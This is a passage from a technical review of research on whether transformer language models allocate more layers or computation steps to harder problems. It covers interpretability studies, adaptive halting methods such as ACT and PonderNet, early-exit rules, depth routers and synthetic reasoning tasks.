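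Curth and colleagues describe this as using more layers to integrate information across tokens as chains get longer. In the pretrained models, this mainly meant starting the integration in earlier layers rather than continuing it into deeper ones. Story length may also account for some of the change. A longer story has more words after the changed one, so the information can reach the answer by more routes. Restoring only the changed word may then have less effect, even if the model is not composing relations more deeply.

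The results for pretrained models are also limited because many of these models were bad at the task, and the patching experiments included every story on which the model changed its answer, whether or not either answer was correct. The experiment also did not use the chat format that Phi-4-Reasoning was trained for. On ten-hop stories, this model's readouts were right up to 50 percent of the time at some intermediate layers but only 10 percent of the time at the final layer, where its top prediction was often a blank line to be filled in.

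Counting hops also overstates the difficulty of some stories. The brother of a person's brother is usually another brother, so a chain of siblings takes little composing. Curth and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models paid less attention to sibling relations than to other relations, probably for this reason. Longer stories contain a higher proportion of sibling relations because the generator builds family trees with only three generations. A ten-hop story may therefore involve only a few steps that change the answer.

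### What further training changes

The clearest evidence that transformers can use more depth on harder problems comes from models trained on the task itself. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 family stories, using either full fine-tuning, which changed all the weights, or LoRA, which trained small additions to the attention weights only. In both cases the loss covered only the answer token.

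After full fine-tuning, the readouts became correct at earlier layers for short chains than for long ones, especially in the larger models. Patching also showed that the models combined information over much more of the network. After LoRA, the readouts became correct at about the same layer for every chain length, as they had before training. In the same models, however, patching showed some adaptation, with information starting to move earlier and finishing later in longer chains.

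Full fine-tuning made GPT-2 XL lose its ability to predict ordinary language. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 14.2 before fine-tuning, 14.5 after LoRA and more than 1,000 after full fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned model also did worse than the LoRA version on stories of 11 to 15 hops, which were longer than any in training. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to spread ten hops over all its layers has no layers left for an eleventh. Changing every weight to fit 1,000 stories may instead have made the model rely on features of those stories that do not carry over to longer ones.

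Their explanation for the difference between the two methods is that a general language model needs some of its layers for other work, such as assembling words from their tokens in the early layers. LoRA left this stage in place, while full fine-tuning used those layers for family relations as well. If this is right, an ordinary language model might have few spare layers for a hard problem, even if it could in principle learn to allocate layers by difficulty.

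Csordás and colleagues also found more adaptive models when they trained from scratch. They trained an ordinary transformer and MoEUT, each with 244 million parameters, on the arithmetic part of a DeepMind mathematics dataset. MoEUT shares weights between layers, so it can reuse what it has learned at one depth at another. They trained one version of each model to predict both questions and answers, and another to predict only the answers.

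All the models trained from scratch used more depth for later steps of a calculation, as measured by residual erasure. The effect was larger in MoEUT and in the versions trained only on answers. The ordinary transformer that also learned to predict the questions made little use of the second half of its layers, much like the large language models. The researchers suggest that predicting a question, which is mostly guesswork, takes up capacity the model could otherwise use to solve it. The result rests on four examples that they inspected by hand.

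The same training did not have this effect on a model that already knew language. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the arithmetic problems for 10,000 steps. The upper layers then seemed to matter more to later tokens, but in individual prompts the change affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer. Training only on the answers made no difference here. This partly conflicts with the large effect that Curth and colleagues found after full fine-tuning, though they used smaller and older models and their training destroyed the models' other abilities.

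*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that when networks of 8 to 128 layers were trained only on logic problems, the reliability of their direct answers depended mainly on the number of layers. On problems no deeper than those in training, the deepest networks did about as well answering directly as they did writing out steps. Yao, Du and colleagues similarly found that the number of layers needed to answer chained questions grows with the number of hops. Comparing networks of different depths shows how many layers a problem requires, but not whether a 128-layer network uses fewer of its layers on easy problems.

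### Why the studies disagree

Curth and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to averaging over answers in which most tokens are easy. Suppose a harder problem makes the model rely on 20 more layers at five tokens of a 100-token solution. The solution's average effective depth then rises by one layer, which is smaller than many of the unexplained differences in Hu, Zhou and Zhang's results.

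This criticism applies less to the depth score, because Csordás and colleagues took the largest change over all positions and prompts before averaging over layers. But a single token in any of the 20 examples can then determine the value for a pair of layers. The easy and hard sets will therefore get similar scores if each contains one token for which the model uses the upper layers heavily.

Another explanation is that the labels do not measure what is difficult for the model. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, report accuracy on a dataset of mathematics problems in five levels. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B fell from 26.9 percent on the lowest level to 1.3 percent on the highest. But Llama 3.2 3B scored 23.2 percent on the third level, 23.4 on the fourth and 25.8 on the fifth, so the top three levels were not in order of difficulty for that model. A depth score could also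 easily miss a modest effect with 20 examples per level.

Li and colleagues also searched for alternative ways to run the layers of each pretrained model, skipping some and repeating others, until the model gave the right answer. In most of their models, harder problems more often needed such a change, and they conclude that harder inputs require more complex computation. They counted a problem as needing a change whenever the ordinary model failed on it and the search succeeded, which explains much of the pattern. For Qwen2.5-3B, that was about 69 percent of the solvable problems on the lowest level and 97 percent on the highest, because the ordinary model solved so few of the hard ones. For Llama 3.2 3B, it was about 55 percent on both levels. The search also had access to the correct answer and could try many combinations, so some of its successes may have been lucky.

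The number of hops in a question is a more objective label than a difficulty level, but it may not match the steps a model takes. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, the dataset that Csordás and colleagues used. They copied the model's internal states into a separate prompt that made it put their contents into words. At the last token of the question, the final answer first became readable at layer 10.1 on average for two-hop questions, 4.6 for three-hop questions and 4.2 for four-hop questions. In the four-hop questions, the first intermediate fact became readable later than the final answer, at layer 5.6, at the position of the person or thing the question starts from.

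If the model worked through the chain one hop per stage, the final answer should appear later as the chain grows. Liu and colleagues propose that the wording of the question prompts the model to recall likely answers early, and that the upper layers then select among them. An answer can be readable early without any reasoning, since a question that asks for a capital city already narrows the possibilities. Liu and colleagues analysed only questions that the model answered correctly, so some of these early guesses were bound to be right. In their tests, disturbing the early states at the last tokens affected Llama 3 8B's answer much less than disturbing the states of the starting entity, so the early answer may play little part in the final one. Still, if hops do not correspond to layers in this dataset, the flat depth score on MQuAKE is weaker evidence about whether models can adapt their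 depth.

Some of the disagreement comes from the measures used. Curth and colleagues applied two of the earlier measures, the size and direction of each layer's update, to their own stories. In pretrained models, the differences between short and long chains were small and varied across model families. In fine-tuned models, the differences were clear, and updates in longer chains were less aligned with the existing residual stream. The controlled task revealed an effect in pretrained models only when combined with a readout at the answer token and patching.

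The studies' results are also more compatible than their conclusions suggest. The pretrained models in the family-story study differed mainly in how early they began to pass information between tokens. An earlier start gives more weight to the lower layers, so it would leave the depth score unchanged or reduce it. Csordás and colleagues tested whether harder problems shift computation to higher layers, and the patching results for pretrained models give little reason to disagree with them on that narrower question.

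### Do hard tasks need the upper layers at all?

The upper layers can still matter when effective depth is flat. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from Llama and Qwen models and tested them on GSM8K. Accuracy dropped sharply when the removed layers were in the middle or upper part of the network. The paper presents this as confirmation that multi-step mathematics relies more on deeper layers than simpler text continuation does. Csordás and colleagues mention earlier research in which removing half of a model's layers hardly affected its score on general knowledge questions but did affect its score on mathematics.

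This contrast may come more from the length of the answers than from depth. Suppose removing a layer makes the model choose a wrong token one time in a hundred, whatever the task. A one-token answer to a general knowledge question would be unaffected 99 percent of the time, but a 100-token mathematics solution only 37 percent of the time. Mathematics would seem to depend far more on the missing layer, even though the layer mattered equally at every token. Comparing one-token answers to both kinds of question would remove the effect of length.

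### Agents, chess and tables

Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, extended layer skipping to AI agents, models that work through a task over several turns by calling tools and reading the results. In one coding task, skipping the middle and upper layers of a Qwen3 model had little effect on later tokens in the first turn, as in the earlier studies. By the fourth turn, skipping layers 10 to 45 had a strong effect. The pattern held in two further sets of tasks covering research, coding and tables, and when Qwen3 read tasks another model had carried out. Cui and Luo conclude that agents use more of their layers as their reasoning becomes more complex.

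A simpler explanation is that the text gets longer. At each turn the model reads all the previous turns, and the skipping measure takes the largest effect over all positions. If each position had a 1 percent chance of showing a strong effect, a text of 100 positions would have about a 63 percent chance of containing at least one, and a text of 1,000 positions would almost certainly contain one. The measure would therefore rise with length even if the model processed every token in the same way. Cui and Luo do not report a comparison between easy and hard tasks of equal length, which would separate the two explanations. Their logit lens results look much like the earlier ones. In the two Qwen3 models, the readouts come close to the final prediction only at 92 to 98 percent of the network's depth.

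A chess model provides a cleaner experiment because its input includes the playing strength it should imitate. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) removed each attention head of the eight-layer model Maia-3 in turn and measured the change in a move's score. He then averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighted by these changes. Raising the playing strength from 700 to 2500 Elo raised this average by 0.5 to 0.9 layers for moves that attack the king and queen at once. The average rose even for serious mistakes, by 0.2 to 0.3 layers, as they became less likely.

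The weights and the position were the same throughout, so a depth score can change when the problem does not. Puzzle difficulty did not predict the size of the shift. Litman found that the solution moved up more than the model's best other move, by 0.15 layers for checkmates in one move, 0.10 for two and 0.12 for three, with overlapping margins of error. This does not show whether harder puzzles start at a deeper layer, because Litman compared how the depths changed with playing strength, not the depths themselves.

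Evidence that harder problems settle later comes from models that predict entries in tables. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) defines the difficulty of a classification task as

D = 1 − (a − 1/C) / (1 − 1/C),

where a is the model's final accuracy and C is the number of classes. A task with two classes and 80 percent accuracy has a difficulty of 0.4, and one on which the model does no better than chance has a difficulty of 1. Predictions became stable at later layers on harder tasks, on average, and the result held for other definitions of difficulty. These models give a single answer for each row, so the researchers, like Curth and colleagues, did not have to average over a long text.

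Defining difficulty by the model's own accuracy makes this result harder to interpret, since an uncertain model may change its answer late whether or not the extra layers help. The study therefore also measured difficulty without using the network, by dividing the distance from a row to the nearest row of a different class by the distance to the nearest row of its own class. Rows with a low ratio are ambiguous because they lie relatively close to another class. The model's predictions for these rows changed more from layer to layer, which suggests that the link between difficulty and late settling is not just a result of defining difficulty by accuracy. This result does not show that the later layers made predictions for ambiguous rows more accurate.

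## Models that choose how long to compute

In an ordinary transformer, researchers can only infer which layers mattered for a hard problem. Other models run more layers or iterations on some tokens than on others, so researchers can count the steps. The count is an imperfect measure of difficulty because it also depends on how heavily training penalizes each step, on the threshold in the exit rule and, in some designs, on the other tokens in the text.

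### Learned halting

Graves designed Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) for recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry a state from each element to the next. With ACT, the network can update its state several times on one element before reading the next.

1. After each update, a small halting unit reads the state and outputs a number h between 0 and 1.
2. The network keeps a running sum of these numbers and stops at the first update, number N, at which the sum reaches 0.99.
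3. The last update gets the remainder R, which is 1 minus the sum of the earlier outputs, in place of its own output.
4. The network's answer is a weighted average of its answers after each of the N updates, with the halting outputs and the remainder as weights. It averages the states in the same way and carries the result forward.
5. During training, each element adds τ(N + R) to the loss. N + R is the ponder cost, and the time penalty τ sets the price of a step.

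Suppose the halting unit outputs 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 for one token. The running sum is 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and then 1.2, so the network stops after the fourth update. The remainder is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the ponder cost is 4.4. If the right answer scored 0, 1, 3 and 4 after the four updates, its averaged score is 2.7, lower than the final 4 because the average includes the earlier scores.

N changes in whole steps, so training cannot change it through small adjustments to the weights. Graves therefore treats N as fixed and trains the network to reduce R. Reducing R raises this token's first three halting outputs, and once they sum to 0.99, the network stops after three updates.

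Graves found that when the penalty is based on the expected number of steps, networks learn to keep it low while still running many steps. For example, a network can set its first halting output to 0.98, just below the limit, the next three to 0 and the fifth to 1. If we read the outputs as probabilities of stopping, the expected number of steps is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.08, but the network has run five. The fifth answer has a weight of only 0.02 in the average, so the network makes the numbers in that answer large enough to dominate.

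Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, removed the averaging. Their halting unit outputs λₙ, the probability of stopping at step n if the network has not stopped earlier, so the overall probability of stopping at step n is

pₙ = λₙ (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ₋₁).

Training runs the network for many steps, computes a loss ℓₙ at each, and minimises

Σ pₙ ℓₙ + β KL(p ‖ g),

where g is a geometric distribution that the experimenter chooses in advance. Its average, 1/λ_p, is the number of steps the experimenter expects, and β sets how strongly training pulls the network towards it. This term also keeps some probability on every number of steps, so that the network goes on trying alternatives. When the trained network runs, it draws at random after each step whether to stop.

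The table applies both methods to the token above, with a maximum of four steps.

| Step | Halting output | Running sum | Weight in ACT | Probability that PonderNet stops here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 |

ACT runs four steps on this token every time. PonderNet runs 3.1 on average and stops after the first step one time in ten, so a single run is a poor measure of how much computation the token receives. If the losses after the four steps were 2.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 0.1 nats, PonderNet's loss weighted by the halting probabilities would be 0.79. With λ_p = 0.5 and β = 0.01, the KL term would add only 0.009.

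*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) brought ACT to transformers. Its model applies one block repeatedly and gives each position in the text its own halting unit. When a position stops, the model copies its state forward so that positions still running can attend to it. Newer looped models have kept parts of these designs. Le and colleagues report that Ouro, for example, weights its prediction losses by learned exit probabilities and regularises the distribution of those probabilities.

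### What the early networks spent their steps on

Graves tested whether a network takes more steps on harder inputs, using a parity task. The input was a list of 64 numbers, between 1 and 64 of which were 1 or −1 and the rest 0, and the network had to tell whether the number of 1s was odd. Without adaptive computation time (ACT), the network got almost 40 percent wrong, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With ACT and a time penalty of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5 percent. In the more successful networks, the number of steps grew roughly linearly with the number of nonzero entries. When the penalty was too high, the number of steps stayed about constant and errors rose sharply on inputs with more nonzero entries.

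This is good evidence that a network can learn to spend more steps on harder inputs, but the number of steps depends on the network's method as much as on the problem. Graves trained 20 networks at each penalty. Those with low penalties took very different numbers of steps, although many of them solved the task. He suggests that some networks work out the parity of larger chunks at a time. On another task, which involved a chain of logic operations, the number of steps rose as expected between five and ten operations, but some networks took more than ten steps for a single operation.

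Banino and colleagues reported that PonderNet solved the same 64-number task in about three steps on average. In a second experiment, they trained networks on lists with up to 48 nonzero entries and tested them on lists with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost always right and took about five steps, while ACT did no better than chance. Banino and colleagues present the increase in steps as adaptation to the complexity of the task, but the two figures come from networks trained on lists of different lengths (64 and 96), so they do not compare easy and hard inputs in one network. PonderNet halts on a whole input at once, which Banino and colleagues prefer to halting separately on each item, so their results cannot show how a model would distribute steps among the tokens of a text.

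For language, Dehghani and colleagues tested the model on bAbI, a set of short artificial stories with questions. They found that it averaged 2.3 steps per position when a question required one fact, 3.1 when it required two and 3.8 when it required three. They conclude that the model adjusts its processing to the number of facts required.

Two features of the experiment weaken that conclusion. Stories that require three facts are much longer, so length could account for some of the increase. Also, each position is a whole sentence rather than a single token, because the model adds the vectors of a sentence's words together before it starts. In the three-fact stories, the model stopped after one or two steps on many sentences and ran much longer on a few, with a standard deviation of 2.2. This would be expected if it used more steps on the relevant sentences, but an average over all sentences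 cannot confirm that it did.

Dehghani and colleagues also tested halting on LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage. People can guess that word only if they have read the whole passage.

| Model | Steps | Perplexity on LAMBADA | Perplexity on ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 319 | 131 |
| Fixed | 8 | 202 | 129 |
| Fixed | 9 | 239 | 129 |
| Halting | 8.2 on average | 142 | 130 |

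On LAMBADA, the halting model was slightly more accurate than fixed models that ran about as many steps, at 19 percent against 17 or 18. It had no advantage on ordinary passages. The gain on LAMBADA would make sense if the model gave the steps to the words that needed them. But Dehghani and colleagues suggest that halting may have worked as a regulariser, which limits overfitting. In that case it could help even if the extra steps went to the wrong words.

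Graves's experiment on Wikipedia text, in which the network predicted one character at a time, is closer to the question of single tokens. ACT hardly changed the error rate, and the network took far fewer steps per character than per input in the artificial tasks. In the passages he plotted, it ran extra steps at the spaces between words and more at commas and full stops. The character after a comma or full stop is nearly always a space, so the extra steps there can't have gone towards a hard next character. Graves suggests that the network used them to predict the coming word or clause, which would be computation for later tokens.

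One of those passages contained two ID numbers, which are as patternless as the random code discussed earlier. The network's loss and uncertainty were high on the digits, but it did not run extra steps on them. Graves expected this, since more computation cannot improve the prediction of a random digit and the time penalty discourages extra steps. The evidence is only one network and two numbers, but it suggests that a network can learn to decide when to stop based on how much more computation would help, and not just on surprisal, as good allocation requires.

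### The price of a step

The number of steps a halting network takes depends on the time penalty. On Graves's logic task, raising the penalty reduced the number of steps to one, where ACT had no effect. Banino and colleagues found that ACT solved parity only at a few settings of the penalty, and even then results varied greatly between runs. PonderNet was less sensitive to its prior average number of steps. With a prior average of ten, it still settled at about three steps, and it failed only when the prior average was close to one.

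If training doesn't penalize computation steps, it gives a network no incentive to use fewer of them. *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* appears to contradict this. Its small character-level transformers have a gate between consecutive layers. For each token, the gate outputs a number p between 0 and 1, and the model multiplies the next layer's contribution by 1 − p. With no penalty, the gates removed the equivalent of 20.4 percent of the computation on Shakespeare's plays. The paper calls this its central finding and concludes that gates learn to match computation to difficulty from the prediction loss alone.

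The starting values of the gates offer a simpler explanation. Each gate begins with a bias of −1, which makes p about 0.27, so an untrained gate lets about 73 percent of a layer's contribution through. The model has six layers and the first always runs in full, so by the paper's formula the saving before any training is

1 − (1 + 5 × 0.73)/6 ≈ 0.22.

Training without a penalty therefore reduced the average saving from about 22 percent to 20 percent. A layer can also compensate for a constant gate by producing larger contributions, so nothing pushes the gates to reopen fully.

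The same starting value affects the paper's comparison of two artificial tasks. The gates let through 34 percent on a copying task and 73 percent on a sorting task, which the paper takes as evidence that sorting needs more depth. The gates learned to close on copying but stayed almost exactly at their starting value on sorting, so the 73 percent is weak evidence of how much computation sorting requires.

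With a penalty, the gates saved computation. At a weight of 0.05, they saved 50.4 percent, and the loss rose by less than half a percent. At a weight of 0.5, they let through only 3.6 percent of the later layers' contributions, and the loss was 5.9 percent worse. The same plays thus seem to need four fifths of the computation or half of it, depending on the penalty's weight.

The paper's evidence about individual characters is a plot of one passage, where the later gates closed more on spaces, punctuation and predictable characters. Graves's network instead ran extra steps at spaces and punctuation. The architectures may explain the difference, because a recurrent network has to prepare the state it carries forward, while a transformer can look back at earlier tokens. Or one plot may mark the character the model is reading and the other the character it is predicting.

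Designers can also change the number of steps after training. *Sparse Universal Transformer* (2023) stops a token once its accumulated halting probability passes 0.999, and reports that changing this threshold can save steps without lowering performance. Some of the steps at the original threshold were therefore unnecessary, regardless of how difficult the tokens were.

Learned halting is also hard to train. A PonderNet-style loss gives more weight to step counts to which the network already assigns high probability, so an early preference can reinforce itself. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trained models to add binary numbers with such a loss, and the results depended on the order of the training data. The halting distribution often put nearly all its probability on one outcome, even with a loss term meant to prevent this. *Universal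 Transformers Need Memory* (2026) describes a broader trend of researchers building looped transformers without ACT. Later work has also questioned how much computation trained halting heads save, since models often perform nearly as well when every token stops early.

### Exits based on confidence

Early exit based on confidence needs no price for computation during training. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* compared three ways to compute the confidence score that decides whether a token leaves after a given layer:

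- the gap between the two highest probabilities in that layer's prediction
- the similarity between the token's state after that layer and its state one layer earlier
- the output of a small classifier trained to predict whether the layer's top token is already the full model's top token.

The model was T5, which has an encoder that reads the input and an eight-layer decoder that writes the output. The probability gap reduced the number of layers most. Computing it requires scoring the whole vocabulary after every layer, so on news summaries the model ran fewer layers but performed more arithmetic operations in total. It still ran faster, because the next layer can start while the scores are being computed.

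The user sets a tolerance, which is how far the early-exit text may differ on average from the full model's text. The researchers then use a statistical test to find the lowest threshold that stays within this tolerance with a probability of at least 95 percent. When summarizing the same articles, the model used an average of 5.73 decoder layers per token with a tolerance of 0.1 and 2.62 with a tolerance of 0.25, so depth depended on the user's tolerance as well as on the text.

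It also depended on a token's position. An early mistake can spoil everything that follows, so the researchers let the threshold fall as the output gets longer:

threshold = 0.9λ + 0.1e^(−τt/N),

where λ is the base threshold, t is the position, N is the maximum length and τ here sets how fast the threshold falls. With λ = 0.8 and τ = 4, the threshold falls from 0.82 at the start to 0.72 at the end. A token with a confidence of 0.75 at some layer would continue if it came first and exit if it came last. This is a sensible way to protect the text, but it means that two equally difficult tokens can run different numbers of layers.

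An ideal rule, which exits at the first layer whose top token matches the final layer's, needed only 1.53 of T5's eight decoder layers on summaries. That is a far smaller share than the 23.45 of 32 layers that Elhoushi and colleagues found for Llama, but the tasks and models differ in ways that favour T5. Its training rewarded every decoder layer for predicting the next token, and its encoder ran in full on the article before the decoder produced any tokens. Much of the computation for an "easy" word in a summary may therefore have happened in the encoder.

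A model can be confident about a difficult token, because confidence measures how concentrated its prediction is, not whether it is right. The early exits that *Variance Is Not Importance* added to Mistral 7B were often confident and wrong. Lowering their confidence threshold from 0.95 to 0.5 raised the computation saved from 6.4 to 26.9 percent, but it also raised perplexity from 15.63 to 47.07. The full model's perplexity was 11.32.

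The paper also concludes that about 30 percent of tokens are "computationally easy", partly because an exit halfway through the network agreed with the full model on 30.2 percent of tokens. That exit was trained on about 8,000 tokens. With 866,000 training tokens, agreement rose to between 35 and 53 percent across three models. The measured share of easy tokens therefore depends on how well the exit is trained.

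Kaplan gives an example of a confident error. Asked how many miles per gallon a car gets if it travels 75 miles on 5 gallons, the full model answered 15. With early exits, the model began with a plausible explanation, then wrote "Miles: 1000", a number that isn't in the question, and repeated itself.

The same level of confidence also means different things on different kinds of text. Kaplan looked for the lowest threshold at which 90 percent of early tokens were ones the full model might have written. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model with an exit halfway up, that threshold was 0.30 for arithmetic problems and 0.98 for explanations in Chinese. By this standard, a single threshold for both would stop too few arithmetic tokens early or too many Chinese ones. The arithmetic threshold is itself suspect, since the standard did not detect the ruined answers.

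Confidence still helps predict whether an early token is acceptable. In Kaplan's tests, the share of acceptable early tokens rose from 32 percent in the lowest-confidence tenth to 99 percent in the highest on arithmetic, and from 6 to 92 percent on prose. With half the computation of the full model, his confidence rule had a perplexity of 3.2, compared with 14.4 for a fixed schedule that ran the full network on every second or fourth token. An exit rule can thus identify where it is safe to stop without being a good guide to difficulty, since the model runs every layer on random digits and exits early on confident mistakes.

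### Stopping when the state stops changing

Another kind of rule stops a token when further computation no longer seems to change it. *ADEPT* (Yoo, Malla and colleagues, 2026) applies this to ordinary transformers. It scales a token's states from all earlier layers to the same length, adds them up, and compares the direction of the sum with that of the current state. The token exits when the similarity reaches a threshold, and a trained module then estimates what its final state would have been. Yoo and colleagues say this adjusts computation to "token complexity". But they choose the threshold to cut computation by a set amount, such as 10 or 20 percent, and the rule contains no separate measure of complexity to check the claim against.

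In ordinary transformers, simpler versions of this idea have done poorly. When *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* used the similarity between successive states as its confidence score, the results were often worse than running the same number of layers for every token. Kaplan found that the similarity between adjacent layers had a rank correlation of −0.12 to 0.11 with whether an early token was acceptable, and that it picked safe exits no better than chance. This makes sense because each layer has its own weights, so a layer that changes nothing is no sign that the next one will also change nothing.

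Looped models are different because every iteration applies the same block. If one iteration leaves every token's state unchanged, later iterations will too, so stopping doesn't change the result. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) describes deep equilibrium networks, looped models that iterate until their states converge, as having this kind of halting rule built in. These networks stop all tokens together. Stopping tokens individually is less reliable, because a token whose state has stopped changing may start changing again when the tokens it attends to change.

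A practical rule also has to let the model stop when successive states or predictions are nearly the same. This can stop it too soon on a problem with several steps, such as a chain of facts where the first hop barely changes the prediction. On a random digit, however, the rule has an advantage over one based on confidence, because the prediction soon settles on equal probabilities for the ten digits and the model can stop even though it is as uncertain as before.

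Huginn is the best-known model to use such a rule. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. Huginn repeats a block of four layers, which receives the original input again at every iteration. During training, the number of iterations varied at random, and the loss applied only to the last one. Because the model works at many depths, it can stop iterating on a token when successive iterations agree, without a trained halting unit.

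The number of iterations before Huginn stops differs between subjects, but this doesn't necessarily reflect how hard the subjects are, because they also differ in vocabulary, question length and how often the training data covered them. Kaplan's comparison of English and Chinese showed how much wording can change a text's exits when the topics are identical. To connect Huginn's iterations with difficulty, an experiment would have to compare easy and hard questions with the same subject and format.

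More iterations may not mean more steps of reasoning. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) read out Huginn's intermediate states while it did arithmetic without writing down its steps, and found little evidence of a structured sequence of steps inside the loop, though it does not rule one out. On GSM8K, Huginn was far more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning than when it relied on more iterations. When a token converges late, the model may be slowly refining a guess.

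### Routers with a fixed budget

*Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) fixes the total amount of computation in advance and, in the layers that use the method, lets the model choose which tokens receive it.

1. A router multiplies each token's state by a learned vector to get a single weight for the token.
2. The layer takes the k tokens with the highest weights and runs attention and the feed-forward part on these tokens only.
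3. The model multiplies the layer's output for each chosen token by the token's weight, so that training can adjust the router, and adds the result to the residual stream.
4. All other tokens pass the layer unchanged.

The best configuration had a router at every other layer, which let through 256 of the 2,048 tokens in a sequence. Every token therefore went through at least half of the layers, and a few went through nearly all of them. A token that skips one layer can still take part in a later one, unlike a token that has exited early. With the same training computation, the models did up to 1.5 percent better than ordinary transformers on the training objective. Other models matched an ordinary transformer's loss with about half the computation per pass.

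Under a fixed budget, a sequence gets the same total computation whether it is a contest proof or a page of stock phrases. A token's depth also depends on the other tokens in the sequence. Suppose a layer processes the two tokens with the highest weights out of four, and one token has a weight of 0.6. If the others have weights of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, the layer processes it. If they have weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, it skips the layer, even though its state is the same.

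Some of those competitors may come later in the text, so they don't exist yet when the model is generating it. Raposo and colleagues solved this by training a small extra component to predict from a token's own state whether it would be among the top k. The component was at least 97 percent accurate soon after training began, and switching to it hardly hurt the results. During generation, the decision no longer depends directly on later tokens, but it approximates a selection that took them into account.

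There is little evidence about which tokens go through more layers. Raposo and colleagues saw that some tokens went through every routed layer while others skipped them whenever possible. Their preliminary analyses suggested that tokens that went through more layers tended to have higher-entropy predictions, which they say "possibly corresponds" to predictions that are harder to make. They don't report how strong the relationship is. Predictions of random digits also have high entropy, and more computation would not improve them, so the correlation cannot show that the extra layers went where they would help most.

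Another reason the router's choices may not follow difficulty is that later tokens can't attend, at a given layer, to a token that skipped it. A router may therefore send an easy token through a layer because later predictions need its contents. For example, a name that is easy to copy might be worth processing at every layer if the next paragraph is about that person. Raposo and colleagues acknowledge this and write that skipping easy predictions is "undoubtedly not all that the network learns".

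Their comparison with random routing leaves the same question open. Models that chose at random which tokens each layer processed did far worse than both ordinary transformers and models with learned routers, so it matters which tokens go through. But when random routing skips a useful token in a layer, later tokens can't attend to it there, and this could account for much of the drop in performance even if all the predictions were equally hard.

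*Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025) uses a router to set how many times a shared block runs on each token. In one set of experiments, the router assigned each token one of the possible depths, and a balancing term in training discouraged it from assigning them all the same one. This term spreads tokens across the depths whether or not their difficulty is spread in the same way.

The results varied with the design of the router. Random choices gave a loss of 3.03. The best learned routers reached 2.91, but another did worse than random, at 3.11. The random router's choices had an entropy of 1.099, which is ln 3, an even split over three depths. The learned router with the lowest loss had an entropy of 0.297, so it apparently sent most tokens to a single depth. If that was the deepest one, its gain came partly from running more iterations, not only from better choices. Another learned router had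 an entropy of 0.915 and almost the same loss, which suggests that a more even spread can do as well. Matching the average number of iterations in the random and learned versions would show how much the choice of tokens contributed, though not whether the chosen tokens were the difficult ones.

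## Tests on tasks whose difficulty is known in advance

Halting models give a step count for every token, but in ordinary text nobody knows how many steps a token needs. In synthetic tasks, the experimenter builds each problem from a chosen number of operations and can then check whether the model uses more steps as that number rises. Graves did this with parity lists, and newer studies do the same with transformers that set a depth for each token.

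Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gives two more reasons for using such tasks. Ordinary text mixes many skills, so a model can lower its average loss by memorising facts without reasoning any better. Small models trained on ordinary text may also lack the skill being studied. In one test, models read the birth years of three people, then read that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and had to give the second group's birth years. Models with 1.3 billion parameters could only guess. A follow-up, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), reports that even models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens could not reliably beat chance on two-hop questions. On a synthetic task, by contrast, one architecture may score 90 percent and another 5. But networks in synthetic experiments train on almost nothing else, so the results show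 what a network can learn under nearly ideal conditions, which may differ from what a general language model does.

### The tasks

MANO tests arithmetic with a remainder. Each problem is an expression in prefix notation, which puts an operator before its two operands, and every result is the remainder after division by 23. For example,

+ × 7 9 − 4 20

means (7 × 9) + (4 − 20), and a model has to reach the answer without writing anything in between:

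1. 7 × 9 = 63, which leaves 17 after subtracting 46.
2. 4 − 20 = −16, which becomes 7 after adding 23.
3. 17 + 7 = 24, which leaves 1.

The answer is the single token 1. The number of operations, L, sets the difficulty, and here L = 3. Steps 1 and 2 do not depend on each other, so a network could do them in parallel.

The other tasks set difficulty in different ways:

- BREVO lists the links of a graph in which some items depend on others, then names one item and asks for everything it depends on, with dependencies first. If a cake needs batter and batter needs eggs and flour, the answer for "cake" is eggs, flour, batter. The number of items, N, sets the difficulty.
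- DEPO lists the links of a closed ring in random order and asks which item comes K places after a given one.
- CLRS-Text poses 30 textbook algorithm problems, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest path through a graph. The size of the input sets the difficulty.
- LANO consists of strings of the digits 1, 2 and 3 that an artificial grammar generates. It has no single difficulty setting, because some points in a string are more ambiguous than others. Researchers run a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure, and measure its work at each token.

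### Two ways to choose a depth

Moosa and colleagues built a family of small looped models called ANIRA to study how models allocate computation. Each has one ordinary layer, then a shared block that can run up to 6 times (14 on MANO), then another ordinary layer. A small component called the decider sets how many times the block runs for each token. A token that has stopped keeps its state, which other tokens can still read.

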